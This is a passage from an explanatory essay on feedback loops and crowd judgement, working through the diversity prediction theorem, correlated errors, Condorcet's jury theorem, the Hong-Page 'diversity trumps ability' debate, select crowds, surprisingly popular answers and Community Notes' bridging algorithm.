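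A large company can make up for the losses from exploring, because it will use what it learns in later hiring. The firms in Komiyama and Noda's model hire only once, so each would bear those losses while others benefited from the knowledge. Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy for hiring workers the market knows little about. In their model, the subsidy can end once firms have enough data, because the variety among candidates then keeps firms learning. They also examine the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each opening. An interview gives an underestimated candidate a chance to show their skill, but it can also displace a stronger majority candidate, so they favour using the rule only temporarily.

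### Recommendations

Recommender systems on music and video platforms continually predict what each user will like, show the items with the highest predictions and retrain on the clicks. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, point out that only recommended items receive this feedback. If two songs are equally appealing but one gets no clicks the first few times it appears, the system may stop showing it and never collect the clicks that would correct the mistake. Testing songs with lower predictions does little harm, since an unwanted song wastes a few seconds of a listener's time, whereas a wasted patrol or a bad hire does much more harm.

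Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce bias in recommender systems but have rarely tested them in a feedback loop. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on fixed data, without updating the model. In their own review, they screened 347 records and found only 24 studies that tested a remedy over repeated rounds, in simulations or on live users. Of these, 54% measured only performance, such as how often people clicked, and did not check whether the results were fair. One-off tests can be misleading because some remedies that reduce bias at first stop working after many rounds of retraining.

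The feedback loop can also distort evaluation. If a platform tests its system on clicks that the system's own recommendations produced, the test data include few of the items that the system should have recommended but didn't, so those mistakes barely affect the score.

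## What averaging a crowd removes and what it leaves

Exploration helps when nobody has collected the outcomes that would correct an estimate. When several people can judge the same case, averaging their judgements may be cheaper. Averaging removes some kinds of error but not others, and fairly simple algebra shows which.

### An identity for averages

Suppose the truth is T, one judge's guess is x, and the average of all the guesses is c. The judge's error is the distance from the judge to the crowd plus the distance from the crowd to the truth:

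x − T = (x − c) + (c − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − T)² = (x − c)² + (c − T)² + 2(x − c)(c − T)

Now take the average over all the judges. The last term disappears, because c − T is the same for everyone and the distances x − c add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance between the guesses and the crowd's mean. Researchers usually call this the diversity prediction theorem, after work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In machine learning, Krogh and Vedelsby published the same identity in 1994 for ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are combined.

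Here is how it works for four guesses when the truth is 100.

| Guesses | Crowd's mean | Average individual squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 95, 110, 135 | 105 | 437.5 | 412.5 | 25 |
| The same, with 20 added to each | 125 | 1,037.5 | 412.5 | 625 |
| 60 instead of 80 | 100 | 737.5 | 737.5 | 0 |
| 175 instead of 135 | 115 | 1,537.5 | 1,312.5 | 225 |

Adding 20 to every guess leaves the spread unchanged but makes the crowd's squared error 25 times larger.

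Because the spread can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, however biased they are and however much they copied one another. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the identity holds only for squared error and the mean. With Galton's median, the crowd can do worse than its average member. If the truth is 100 and the guesses are 100, 100, 120, 120 and 120, the median's squared error is 400 and the members' average squared error is 240.

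The guarantee also allows the average to do worse than most of the crowd. If the true value is 100 and five people guess 99, 100, 101, 102 and 150, the mean is 110.4 and four of the five did better. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, checked for such cases in 8,650 rounds of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict figures such as American economic output. The average forecast beat most of the forecasters in 66.8% of rounds and all of them in only 1.7%. In one round, 85% of the 39 forecasters did better than the average because four others were far off.

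Reia and Fontanari conclude that the theorem is largely irrelevant to whether anyone should rely on a crowd, but this is too strong if large mistakes are especially harmful. Someone who picked a forecaster at random in that round would probably have done better than the average, but might have picked one of the four.

### Why more diversity need not help

A more diverse crowd can be less accurate even though the spread has a minus sign in front of it, because changing a guess changes both terms on the right-hand side. In the table, replacing 80 with 60 increases the spread and happens to make the crowd exactly right. Replacing 135 with 175 increases the spread even more, but the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 225.

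Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticises Page for saying in a lecture that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity (the spread of its members' guesses) is small. A crowd can have both a large error and a large spread if its members' individual errors are larger still. In Romaniega's example with two guesses, the spread more than triples and the crowd's squared error becomes over forty times larger. Romaniega also notes that Page was more careful in *The Diversity Bonus*, where he wrote that picking the most diverse team makes even less sense than picking the most accurate individuals.

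If the average individual squared error is below 50, the crowd's squared error must be below 50 too. Spread alone, however large, puts no upper limit on the crowd's error. But when the members of two crowds are equally accurate on average, the crowd with the larger spread has the smaller error under the identity.

For ensembles of models, Wood and colleagues derive a related formula in which the expected loss is the average bias plus the average variance minus diversity. They conclude that developers should not try to maximise diversity, because changes that increase it can also increase the other two terms.

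In real forecasts, more disagreement tends to go with larger errors. Reia and Fontanari found a correlation of 0.31 between the spread of economists' forecasts for the current quarter and the size of the crowd's error, and 0.14 for forecasts a year ahead. Some quarters are harder to predict, and in those quarters economists disagree more and their average misses by more, so the correlation doesn't show that a dissenting economist makes a crowd worse. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had no bias, the correlation was still positive.

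A fairer test would compare more and less diverse groups on the same question. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked 105 students to guess how many sweets were in a jar, then drew thousands of random groups from the guesses. The correlation between the spread of a group's guesses and the group's error was between −0.005 and 0.07, depending on group size, so the spread alone was almost useless for predicting accuracy.

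### Shared bias and correlated errors

The identity describes guesses that people have already made. To predict how accurate a crowd will be, we need to know where its errors come from. Suppose each judge's error is b + u, where b is a bias that all the judges share and u is the rest of the error, which averages zero over many cases and has variance σ². The error correlation ρ is the correlation between any two judges' values of u. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

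The crowd's error is b plus the average of N values of u. The variance of their sum contains σ² once for each judge and ρσ² once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average, and adding b² gives

expected squared error = b² + σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

If ρ isn't negative, this falls towards b² + ρσ² as N grows but never goes below it. The table below shows the expected squared error for interviewers whose scores for applicants are 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

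| Interviewers | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 180 | 276 |
| 100 | 104 | 223 |
| No limit | 100 | 220 |

If interviewers' errors are correlated, adding more interviewers to the original five reduces the error from 276 to 220 at best. Removing the shared bias of those five instead would reduce it to 176.

Bias and correlation are easy to confuse because both make a crowd err in the same direction. Interviewers share a bias if they all learned from a manual that taught them to rate applicants too low, since they will then underrate applicants in case after case. Their errors are correlated if they all read the same misleading reference letter, which may lead them all to rate one applicant too high, while another letter may lead them all to rate the next too low. For a single applicant the effect is the same, and adding interviewers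 with the same manual or the same letter won't help. Over many applicants, the errors from the letters tend to cancel, but the error from the manual remains.

Reia and Fontanari calculated how far each crowd of economists would probably have missed if its members had been unbiased and independent. In 85% of rounds, the actual miss was too large to be plausibly due to chance. Either bias or correlated errors could explain this, since an unexpected recession can surprise every forecaster at once, but they take it as evidence of bias. Shared error of either kind makes a crowd less likely to beat most of its members. Simulated crowds with neither kind did so in 99.8% of rounds, compared with 66.8% for the economists.

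The students' guesses about the jar show the effect of bias alone. The jar held 636 sweets, but the average guess was 531. When Nobre and Fontanari drew random groups from the 105 guesses, groups of five were the most likely to have an average within 5% of the truth, with a 14% chance. A single guess was more likely to be that close than the average of 20 or more guesses.

Small crowds do better here only if near-perfect answers are all that count. From the published spread, the typical miss (the square root of the expected squared error) works out at about 245 sweets for one student, 143 for five, 114 for twenty and 105 for all of them. Larger groups were more accurate overall, but their averages settled on the wrong number, while small groups occasionally landed near the right one by luck. When 139 students estimated the length of a paper strip, their average was 22.0 cm and the true length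 was 22.4 cm. With so little bias, larger groups were more likely than small ones to be within 5%.

The formula also works when judges have different biases. In that case b is their average bias, so if half the judges are 10 points too high and half are 10 points too low, b is 0. Wood and colleagues credit Ueda and Nakano (1996) with the general version for models, which uses the members' bias, variance and covariance (the unscaled form of correlation). In this version, a better choice of members can lower the floor in two ways. The new members can have biases in the opposite direction, or their errors can be less correlated with everyone else's. Experiments on crowd composition test whether particular kinds of diversity do either.

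### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

If N independent judges have a noise variance of σ²/N, we can ask how many of them would match a correlated crowd. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the noise term in the formula gives the effective number of judges:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
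| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand judges are worth slightly more than three independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect, limits a crowd of any size to the worth of 100. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, used a more general model and found that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". The effective number accounts only for noise, so a crowd worth 100 independent judges may still have a large bias. The same arithmetic applies to AI models, whose error correlations researchers have also measured.

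Correlation also makes a crowd look more reliable than it is. The expected spread of the individual estimates equals the average individual's expected squared error minus the crowd's, which is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/N). This formula does not include b or anything else that indicates where the truth lies. The scores of the hundred interviewers with correlated errors would have a standard deviation of about 17 points. An analyst who assumed the errors were independent would divide this by √100 and report that the average was probably within about 2 points of the truth, when its typical error would be 15 points.

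Errors can also be negatively correlated, so that one judge tends to be too high when another is too low. Averaging two judges whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 reduces error as much as averaging four independent judges. Such a negative correlation is hard to achieve across a large crowd, because two people who each tend to err in the opposite direction from a third will often err in the same direction as each other. Among 100 judges, the average correlation between pairs can't be lower than about −0.01.

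### Majority votes

Many of the decisions in a feedback loop are yes-or-no, such as whether to interview an applicant or whether a face looks sad. A group can pool these by majority vote, and Condorcet's jury theorem describes what happens if the votes are independent. If each of N voters, with N odd, has the same probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

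where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N.

| Voters | Majority is right if p = 0.6 | Majority is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 1,001 | More than 99.99% | Less than 0.01% |

As the crowd grows, the share of correct votes approaches p. Majority rule then gives the right answer if that share is 60% and the wrong one if it is 40%, because a vote count shows only which answer most people favour, not whether they favour it for good reasons.

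We can see the same thing by adding two voters to a group. They can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote and they both vote against it. When p is 0.6, the chance that they correct a wrong majority is proportional to 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144, and the chance that they overturn a right one is proportional to 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. When p is 0.4, these numbers swap, and every added pair makes the majority less reliable.

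Averaging more people's estimates does not reduce a bias they share. In a majority vote, if a bias leads most people to the wrong answer, the chance that the majority is wrong gets close to 100% as the crowd grows. A classifier trained on many labels can exaggerate a small bias in those labels for the same reason.

Majority voting also lacks the guarantee that the crowd will do at least as well as its average member. Suppose three voters answer five questions and each gets three right. If all three are right on two questions and only one is right on each of the others, the majority gets two out of five. If instead all three are right on one question, all three are wrong on another, and two are right on each of the remaining three, the majority gets four out of five. The voters disagree on three questions in both cases. Wood and colleagues show more generally that when answers are either right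 or wrong, the effect of disagreement depends on what the correct answers are.

### What correlated votes do

A secret ballot doesn't make votes independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists causes that can affect many voters who never influence one another, including shared evidence, a shared method and even the heat in the room. Some questions are also misleading, so most people get them wrong for the same reason.

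Suppose voters are right 70% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, as in the left-hand column of the table. But a majority of 11 is right 71.1% of the time instead of 75.3%, and a majority of 101 is right 75.0% of the time instead of 97.9%. No larger crowd can do better than 75%, because a large crowd gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. This happens even though the correlation between any two voters is only 0.125.

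Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem for crowds of this kind. It assumes that questions that mislead people are no more common than questions that help them to the same degree. Under the theorem, larger crowds do better than small ones but remain fallible at any size, whereas Condorcet concluded that a huge crowd is practically infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also rejects Condorcet's conclusion as untenable.

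Correlation between voters doesn't always limit a crowd's accuracy. Ladha showed in 1992 that a large majority still becomes almost certain to be right if the average covariance between voters is small enough, according to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017). Pivato extends this result to other voting rules and to averages, and shows that it can hold when people influence one another through a social network, as long as the network is not too densely connected.

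The formula for the effective number shows why. Imagine 1,000 people in villages of ten, where neighbours' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and people from different villages are independent. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.0045, so the crowd is worth about 182 independent judges, and adding more villages increases that number without limit. If everyone instead reads the same newspaper and this gives every pair a correlation of 0.1, the crowd is never worth more than ten independent judges, however large it is. Pivato also describes Dietrich and List's result that if all voters rely on a few unreliable sources, even a huge electorate can be no more reliable than those sources.

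A model that advises many people could be such a source. Boland, Proschan and Tong studied a similar arrangement in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability q and otherwise votes independently, with probability p of being right. When the leader is wrong, the expected share of voters who are right is (1 − q)p, so a large crowd can reliably outvote the leader only if that share is more than half. If voters are right 60% of the time on their own, q has to be below one-sixth. Above that, even a crowd of thousands repeats the leader's mistakes and is only as accurate as the leader.

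In the faces experiment, people who disagreed with the network switched to its answer 32.7% of the time. If voters copied a leader at that rate, they would have to be right more than 74% of the time on their own for the majority of a large group to overrule the leader's errors. The people who labelled the faces were right 63% of the time.

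## Which kinds of diversity have improved crowds

If shared errors limit a crowd, it might help to choose members who err differently, even if they are individually less skilled. Hong and Page made the best-known argument for this in their 2004 paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem and can hire either 20 of the top scorers or 20 people picked at random. They found that the random 20 do better as a group under some conditions, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". Universities, companies and political theorists have cited it since.

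### A search around a circle

In Hong and Page's model, group members search for a good solution instead of estimating a number. The 2,000 possible solutions lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver has a heuristic (a rule for searching) of three step sizes between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 2, 4 and 7 that starts at point 112 first checks point 114 and moves there if its value is higher. It then checks four points ahead of its current position, then seven, then two again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, the next member starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when nobody can improve on the current point.

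Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible heuristics by how well each did alone. They then compared a group of the best with a group picked at random, averaging the results over 50 trials.

| Group | Best performers | Random members |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members, steps of up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 members, steps of up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 members, steps of up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

The solvers in the random groups were almost as able as the top solvers. In one run, the best solver working alone scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, and the top ten averaged only 1.5 points more than the random ten. Ability usually varies much more in a real pool of applicants.

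But the random groups had more step sizes to try, and a group gets stuck only at a point where every member is stuck. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). On one circle, the nine best solvers had only five step sizes between them (2, 4, 5, 6 and 12), while nine random solvers have about 11 of the 12 on average. The best solvers did well by using many of the same steps, so they also got stuck at the same points.

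### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that

- no solver ever moves to a worse solution
- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point
- at every other solution, at least one solver in the population can find an improvement
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

The theorem then states that, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, for which N₁ solvers drawn at random outperform the best N₁ out of N solvers drawn at random. In a 2007 book, Page wrote that the claim is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

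In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticizes both the theorem and the simulation. She uses a die to explain that the proof depends on drawing many copies of the same few solvers. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, and together the six always find the best solution, because the third assumption guarantees that someone can improve on anything else. If you instead roll 10,000 times and keep the best fifty, they will all be copies of the single best solver. Those fifty get stuck exactly where one copy does, so the random fifty do better.

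An employer choosing from a pool of applicants cannot hire fifty copies of the best one. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs a further condition about solutions with equal values. Grim and colleagues accept this correction but consider it easy to make. They base the case for diversity on the simulation, where the best solvers are similar but not identical. This seems right, because the theorem shows that a group with every possible approach beats a group with only one, which few people would dispute, and it does not quantify how much skill is worth giving up for variety.

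Thompson argued that the random groups in the simulation won because they were random, not because they were diverse. Randomness often improves algorithms. As evidence, Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and these groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

That measure compares heuristics position by position, so it counts 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although both solvers take the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that repeated as few step sizes as possible, and these groups clearly beat the random ones. Singer also defended diversity as the explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (abstract on PhilPeople). Thompson's critics have the better argument on this point, but the exchange also shows that it is easy to measure the wrong kind of difference, even in a model where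 each member is three numbers.

### When experts are experts

The values on Hong and Page's circle are random, so a heuristic that works well on one circle has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore argue that the best performers succeed through luck rather than expertise. An expert who can judge the fuel economy of this year's cars should also do well with next year's.

To model that kind of skill, they made neighbouring solutions similar in value by setting random heights at points an average of x apart and drawing straight lines between them. With steps of up to 12, the random groups' advantage disappeared once x reached about 4, and the best performers won beyond that. At about the same smoothness, solvers who did well on one circle began to do well on others.

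The best performers led only slightly, scoring 0.760 against the random groups' 0.756 when x was 6. Their lead also depended on how many approaches were available. When x was 8 and solvers could take steps of up to 24, the random groups won again. As a rough rule, the random groups won when the longest available step was at least three times x. Diversity is therefore most useful when the experts have left many promising approaches untried.

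Groups may also not have to be all experts or all random members. The online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* tested mixed groups of nine. On smooth circles, when members took turns, groups with seven or eight top performers and one or two random members did better than nine top performers. When members searched at the same time, groups with three or four top performers and five or six random members did best. The supplement scales these results so that the best group scores 1 and the worst scores 0, which hides how small the differences may be.

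*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeated Hong and Page's simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy*, which Grim and Singer co-wrote, says the model shows that diversity can help a group, but not that it generally does.

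The model also assumes that its members can always see which of two solutions has the higher value, so a bad suggestion doesn't harm the group. This matters for biased data because interviewers scoring an applicant, for example, cannot check their scores this way. If one of them is badly wrong, the error goes into the average.

*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that, in earlier research on real groups, diversity mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability mattered more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. The "diversity trumps ability" theorem assumes a difficult problem, so it might have led us to expect the reverse.

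### A thousand questions

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) reports an unusually broad test of crowds that estimate rather than search. The researchers collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people in the United States to 1,000 questions in 50 subjects, ranging from the populations of countries to the emotions in photographs. Students picked the questions at random from existing lists, which reduces the risk that the researchers chose questions that suit crowds. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the rest.

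On an average question, the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so around a third of people did better. Which people did better varied from question to question, and even the best individuals sometimes did badly. The crowd was more consistent, so it ranked at about the 85th percentile over the 20 questions in a subject. Asking a crowd is therefore more useful for collecting a thousand labels than for getting one answer, where the gain is modest unless the person asking has no idea whom else to ask.

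These ranks compare the crowd with its members, so a crowd can rank highly and still be far from the truth. Simoiu and colleagues also did not vary who was in the crowd, so their experiment measures the value of pooling but provides little evidence about which members to pool.

### A few good judges

In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) ranked judges by their accuracy on recent questions and averaged only the top few. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, the average of the top five judges was accurate across a wide range of settings, whereas the whole crowd and the single best judge each did well in some and poorly in others. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes one of the data sources, a survey of professional economists by the Philadelphia Fed, and quotes Soll as saying that the method is meant for cases with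 perhaps 30 to 100 people to choose from.

It may seem odd that five people could match a hundred, but correlated errors make most of the hundred redundant. Suppose each judge's noise has a standard deviation of 20 points and there is no shared bias. The formula for averages gives the noise that five better judges could have and still match the hundred:

| Error correlation | Noise in the average of 100 judges | Noise that five judges can each have and still match it |
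|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.1 | 6.6 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.3 | 11.1 points | 16.7 points |

If errors are independent, the five best judges' typical error would have to be less than a quarter as large as the other judges'. At a correlation of 0.3, it would need to be only about 17% smaller. This assumes that the best judges' errors are no more correlated than anyone else's. If they all learned from the same teacher, the advantage of selecting them could vanish, as it did for the best performers on Hong and Page's random circles.

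Later work on forecasting also supports selection. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared prediction markets, where people bet on events, with polls that ask for probabilities. The two methods identified elite forecasters equally well, and the paper recommends small, select crowds. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* ranked judges by how much they contributed to the group's accuracy, instead of by their own accuracy alone. Among 1,233 judges who forecast almost 200 current events, a weighted average of those who contributed positively beat both an equal-weight average and one weighted by individual accuracy. This measure can reward a judge for being right when the others are wrong, but the paper attributes most of the method's success to finding experts who consistently outperform the crowd. It therefore does not show that a poor judge with unusual errors is worth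 adding.

All of these methods need a record of past questions with known answers. An employer who ranks interviewers by how often they agreed with earlier hiring decisions would select for the bias in those decisions.

### Politically mixed crowds

People on opposite political sides often disagree in predictable directions, so politically balanced groups are a natural place to look for opposite errors. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) studied millions of edits to Wikipedia articles. They inferred each editor's politics from whether that person worked more on liberal or conservative subjects, and a survey of editors supported this measure. Articles written by a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives were higher in quality than those written by editors with similar views. The difference was clearest for political articles but also appeared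 in articles on social issues and science.

The study compared existing teams, so some other feature of an article may have attracted both sides and improved its quality. Wikipedia editors also don't judge independently. Mixed teams had longer debates on the discussion pages, more focused on content, so their advantage may come as much from arguing as from errors cancelling out. The effect on science articles also suggests this, since few errors in science writing clearly favor one party.

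*Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 American laypeople judged separately from only the headlines and opening sentences. The average ratings of small panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the fact-checkers' average rating about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another.

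This result is useful in practice because laypeople are plentiful and cost little to hire. But the fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of only about 0.6 with one another, so matching them was not a very demanding standard. The standard also measured agreement with professionals, so any bias the three fact-checkers shared would count as accuracy. The result also doesn't show that political balance made the panels accurate. People who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more, as did those with more political knowledge, so adding Republicans probably lowered the average member's agreement with the fact-checkers. Balance was justified partly because the public might trust a mixed panel more.

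### When the minority knows better

Selection and balance both fail when most of the available people make the same mistake. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that may still find the right answer if a few of them know better. People answer the question and also predict how others will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

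Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is the large, famous city. Suppose 60% say yes and predict, on average, that 85% of people will agree. The other 40% know the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that this is easy to get wrong, so they predict that 70% will say yes.

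| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 79% | 60% |
| No | 21% | 40% |

"No" loses the vote but is nearly twice as popular as people expected, so the method picks it, correctly.

The reasoning behind this assumes that people know how the vote would go in each of two possible worlds but are unsure which world they live in. Suppose 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. Each person then predicts a share between 60% and 90%, depending on how likely they think each world is. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%, which is below the average prediction unless everyone is already certain of the truth. If Philadelphia were the capital, the share would be 90%, which would be above the average prediction. In both cases, the correct answer gets a larger share of the vote than people predicted.

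In tests on several kinds of question, including the value of artworks, the method made 21% to 35% fewer errors than majority votes or methods based on confidence, according to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*. It also did best with dermatologists, but the difference was not statistically significant, probably because members of an all-expert group differ less in what they know.

The method can recover an answer that a vote would miss, but only if a minority know the answer and also know that others don't. This limits its use against the biases in a feedback loop. Interviewers who all learned from the same bad manual would score applicants too low and expect their colleagues to do the same, so no answer would be surprisingly popular. In the faces experiment, the people who leaned slightly towards "sad" probably didn't know they were doing so.

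### Agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, takes a different approach to errors that follow political lines. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and others rate the notes as helpful or not. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This kind of ranking is often called bridging.

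X has published the method. In its basic form, the algorithm models the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is the average level of all ratings, and i_u is how generous this user tends to be. The last term accounts for viewpoint by multiplying the user's position on a scale, f_u, by the note's position, f_n. The product is positive when they are on the same side. The algorithm estimates these positions from patterns in the ratings, so users don't have to state their politics. The note's i_n is the helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain, and it generally needs to be about 0.4 for the note to appear.

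Suppose raters fall into two camps, at +1 and −1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone. Eighty per cent of the people who rate a pair of notes belong to the +1 camp.

| Note | Rating from first camp (80%) | Rating from second camp (20%) | Plain average | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

A plain average would favour note A, which only the larger camp likes. The algorithm attributes A's ratings mostly to viewpoint and shows note B. The real algorithm also penalises large estimates and applies further rules. Unlike a balanced panel, this method does not need equal numbers from each side.

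The record of Community Notes suggests that it rarely shows a bad note but misses many good ones. In a 2024 article in the journal *JAMA*, medical researchers judged about 97% of a sample of published notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes had never appeared. Some of those were surely poor or unnecessary. Others may have been correct but unwelcome to one camp, and the algorithm cannot distinguish these from partisan notes because it measures agreement rather than accuracy. A true note will therefore fail if one side is wrong about the subject, and a false one can pass if both sides share the mistake.

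### When background predicts error

A group label such as party, sex or age helps someone assemble a crowd if it predicts the direction of people's errors. In the following examples, a panel drawn equally from two groups scores something on a scale of 100.

| What they judge | Bias of first group | Bias of second group | Bias of mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that flatters the first group's party | +10 | −10 | 0 |
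| A claim on which one side is more partisan | +4 | −10 | −3 |
| A rumour that both sides believe | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| The weight of an ox | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Political balance works as intended only in the first row. In the second row, the mixed panel is barely better than the first group alone, and would be worse if the first group's bias were +2. In the last two rows, mixing changes nothing. So political difference is a reasonable proxy for differences in error on partisan questions, but a poor one on other questions.

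There is less evidence that diversity of sex, race or age improves crowds. Hong and Page limited their claim to "functional diversity", differences in how people represent and solve problems. They thought it plausible that such differences often follow identity, but warned that groups with more varied identities also tend to have more conflict and more trouble communicating. People who judge separately avoid that conflict. *The Diversity Gap*, a paper on diversity in science, reports that the measured effects of diversity on what groups learn are sometimes positive, often absent and occasionally negative.

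Demographic background should matter most when the judgement depends on experience that only some groups have. For example, speakers of a dialect can label recordings of it that others would mishear. Background should matter least when everyone relies on the same training, news or software. Adding members of a group can also increase the error they were supposed to correct, if they hold a stereotype about their own group.

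An organisation can test which of these applies by giving people from each group some cases with known answers and comparing the direction of their mistakes. A hiring panel, for example, could compare the scores given by male and female interviewers with how well candidates later did the job, including some candidates the panel would have rejected. If both sets of scores are off in the same direction by the same amount, changing the mix of interviewers won't change the panel's bias.

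## What happens when people see each other's judgements

Choosing people who make different mistakes helps less if they then copy one another. Interviewers often compare impressions before they settle on a score, and people who rate films or restaurants can usually see earlier ratings. Researchers disagree about whether seeing other people's judgements makes a crowd's judgements worse.

### Estimates that converge

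*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered factual questions, such as how densely populated Switzerland is. They answered each question five times. Between rounds, some students saw the average answer of their group of 12, some saw every answer in the group and some saw no answers.

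Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw each other's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective answer did not improve. The truth tended to end up near the edge of the narrower range, so someone consulting the group was more likely to overlook it. The students also became more confident as their estimates converged, although they had no good reason to be.

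The identity for averages explains how estimates can converge without the crowd becoming more accurate. In the earlier example of four guesses, where the truth is 100, people could revise their guesses in different ways.

| Who revises | New guesses | Crowd's mean | Average individual squared error | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80, 95, 110, 135 | 105 | 437.5 | 25 |
| All move halfway to the mean | 92.5, 100, 107.5, 120 | 105 | 128.1 | 25 |
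| Only the two worst guessers move halfway to the mean | 92.5, 95, 110, 120 | 104.4 | 145.3 | 19.1 |
| All move halfway to the person who said 95 | 87.5, 95, 102.5, 115 | 100 | 103.1 | 0 |
| All move halfway to the person who said 135 | 107.5, 115, 122.5, 135 | 120 | 503.1 | 400 |

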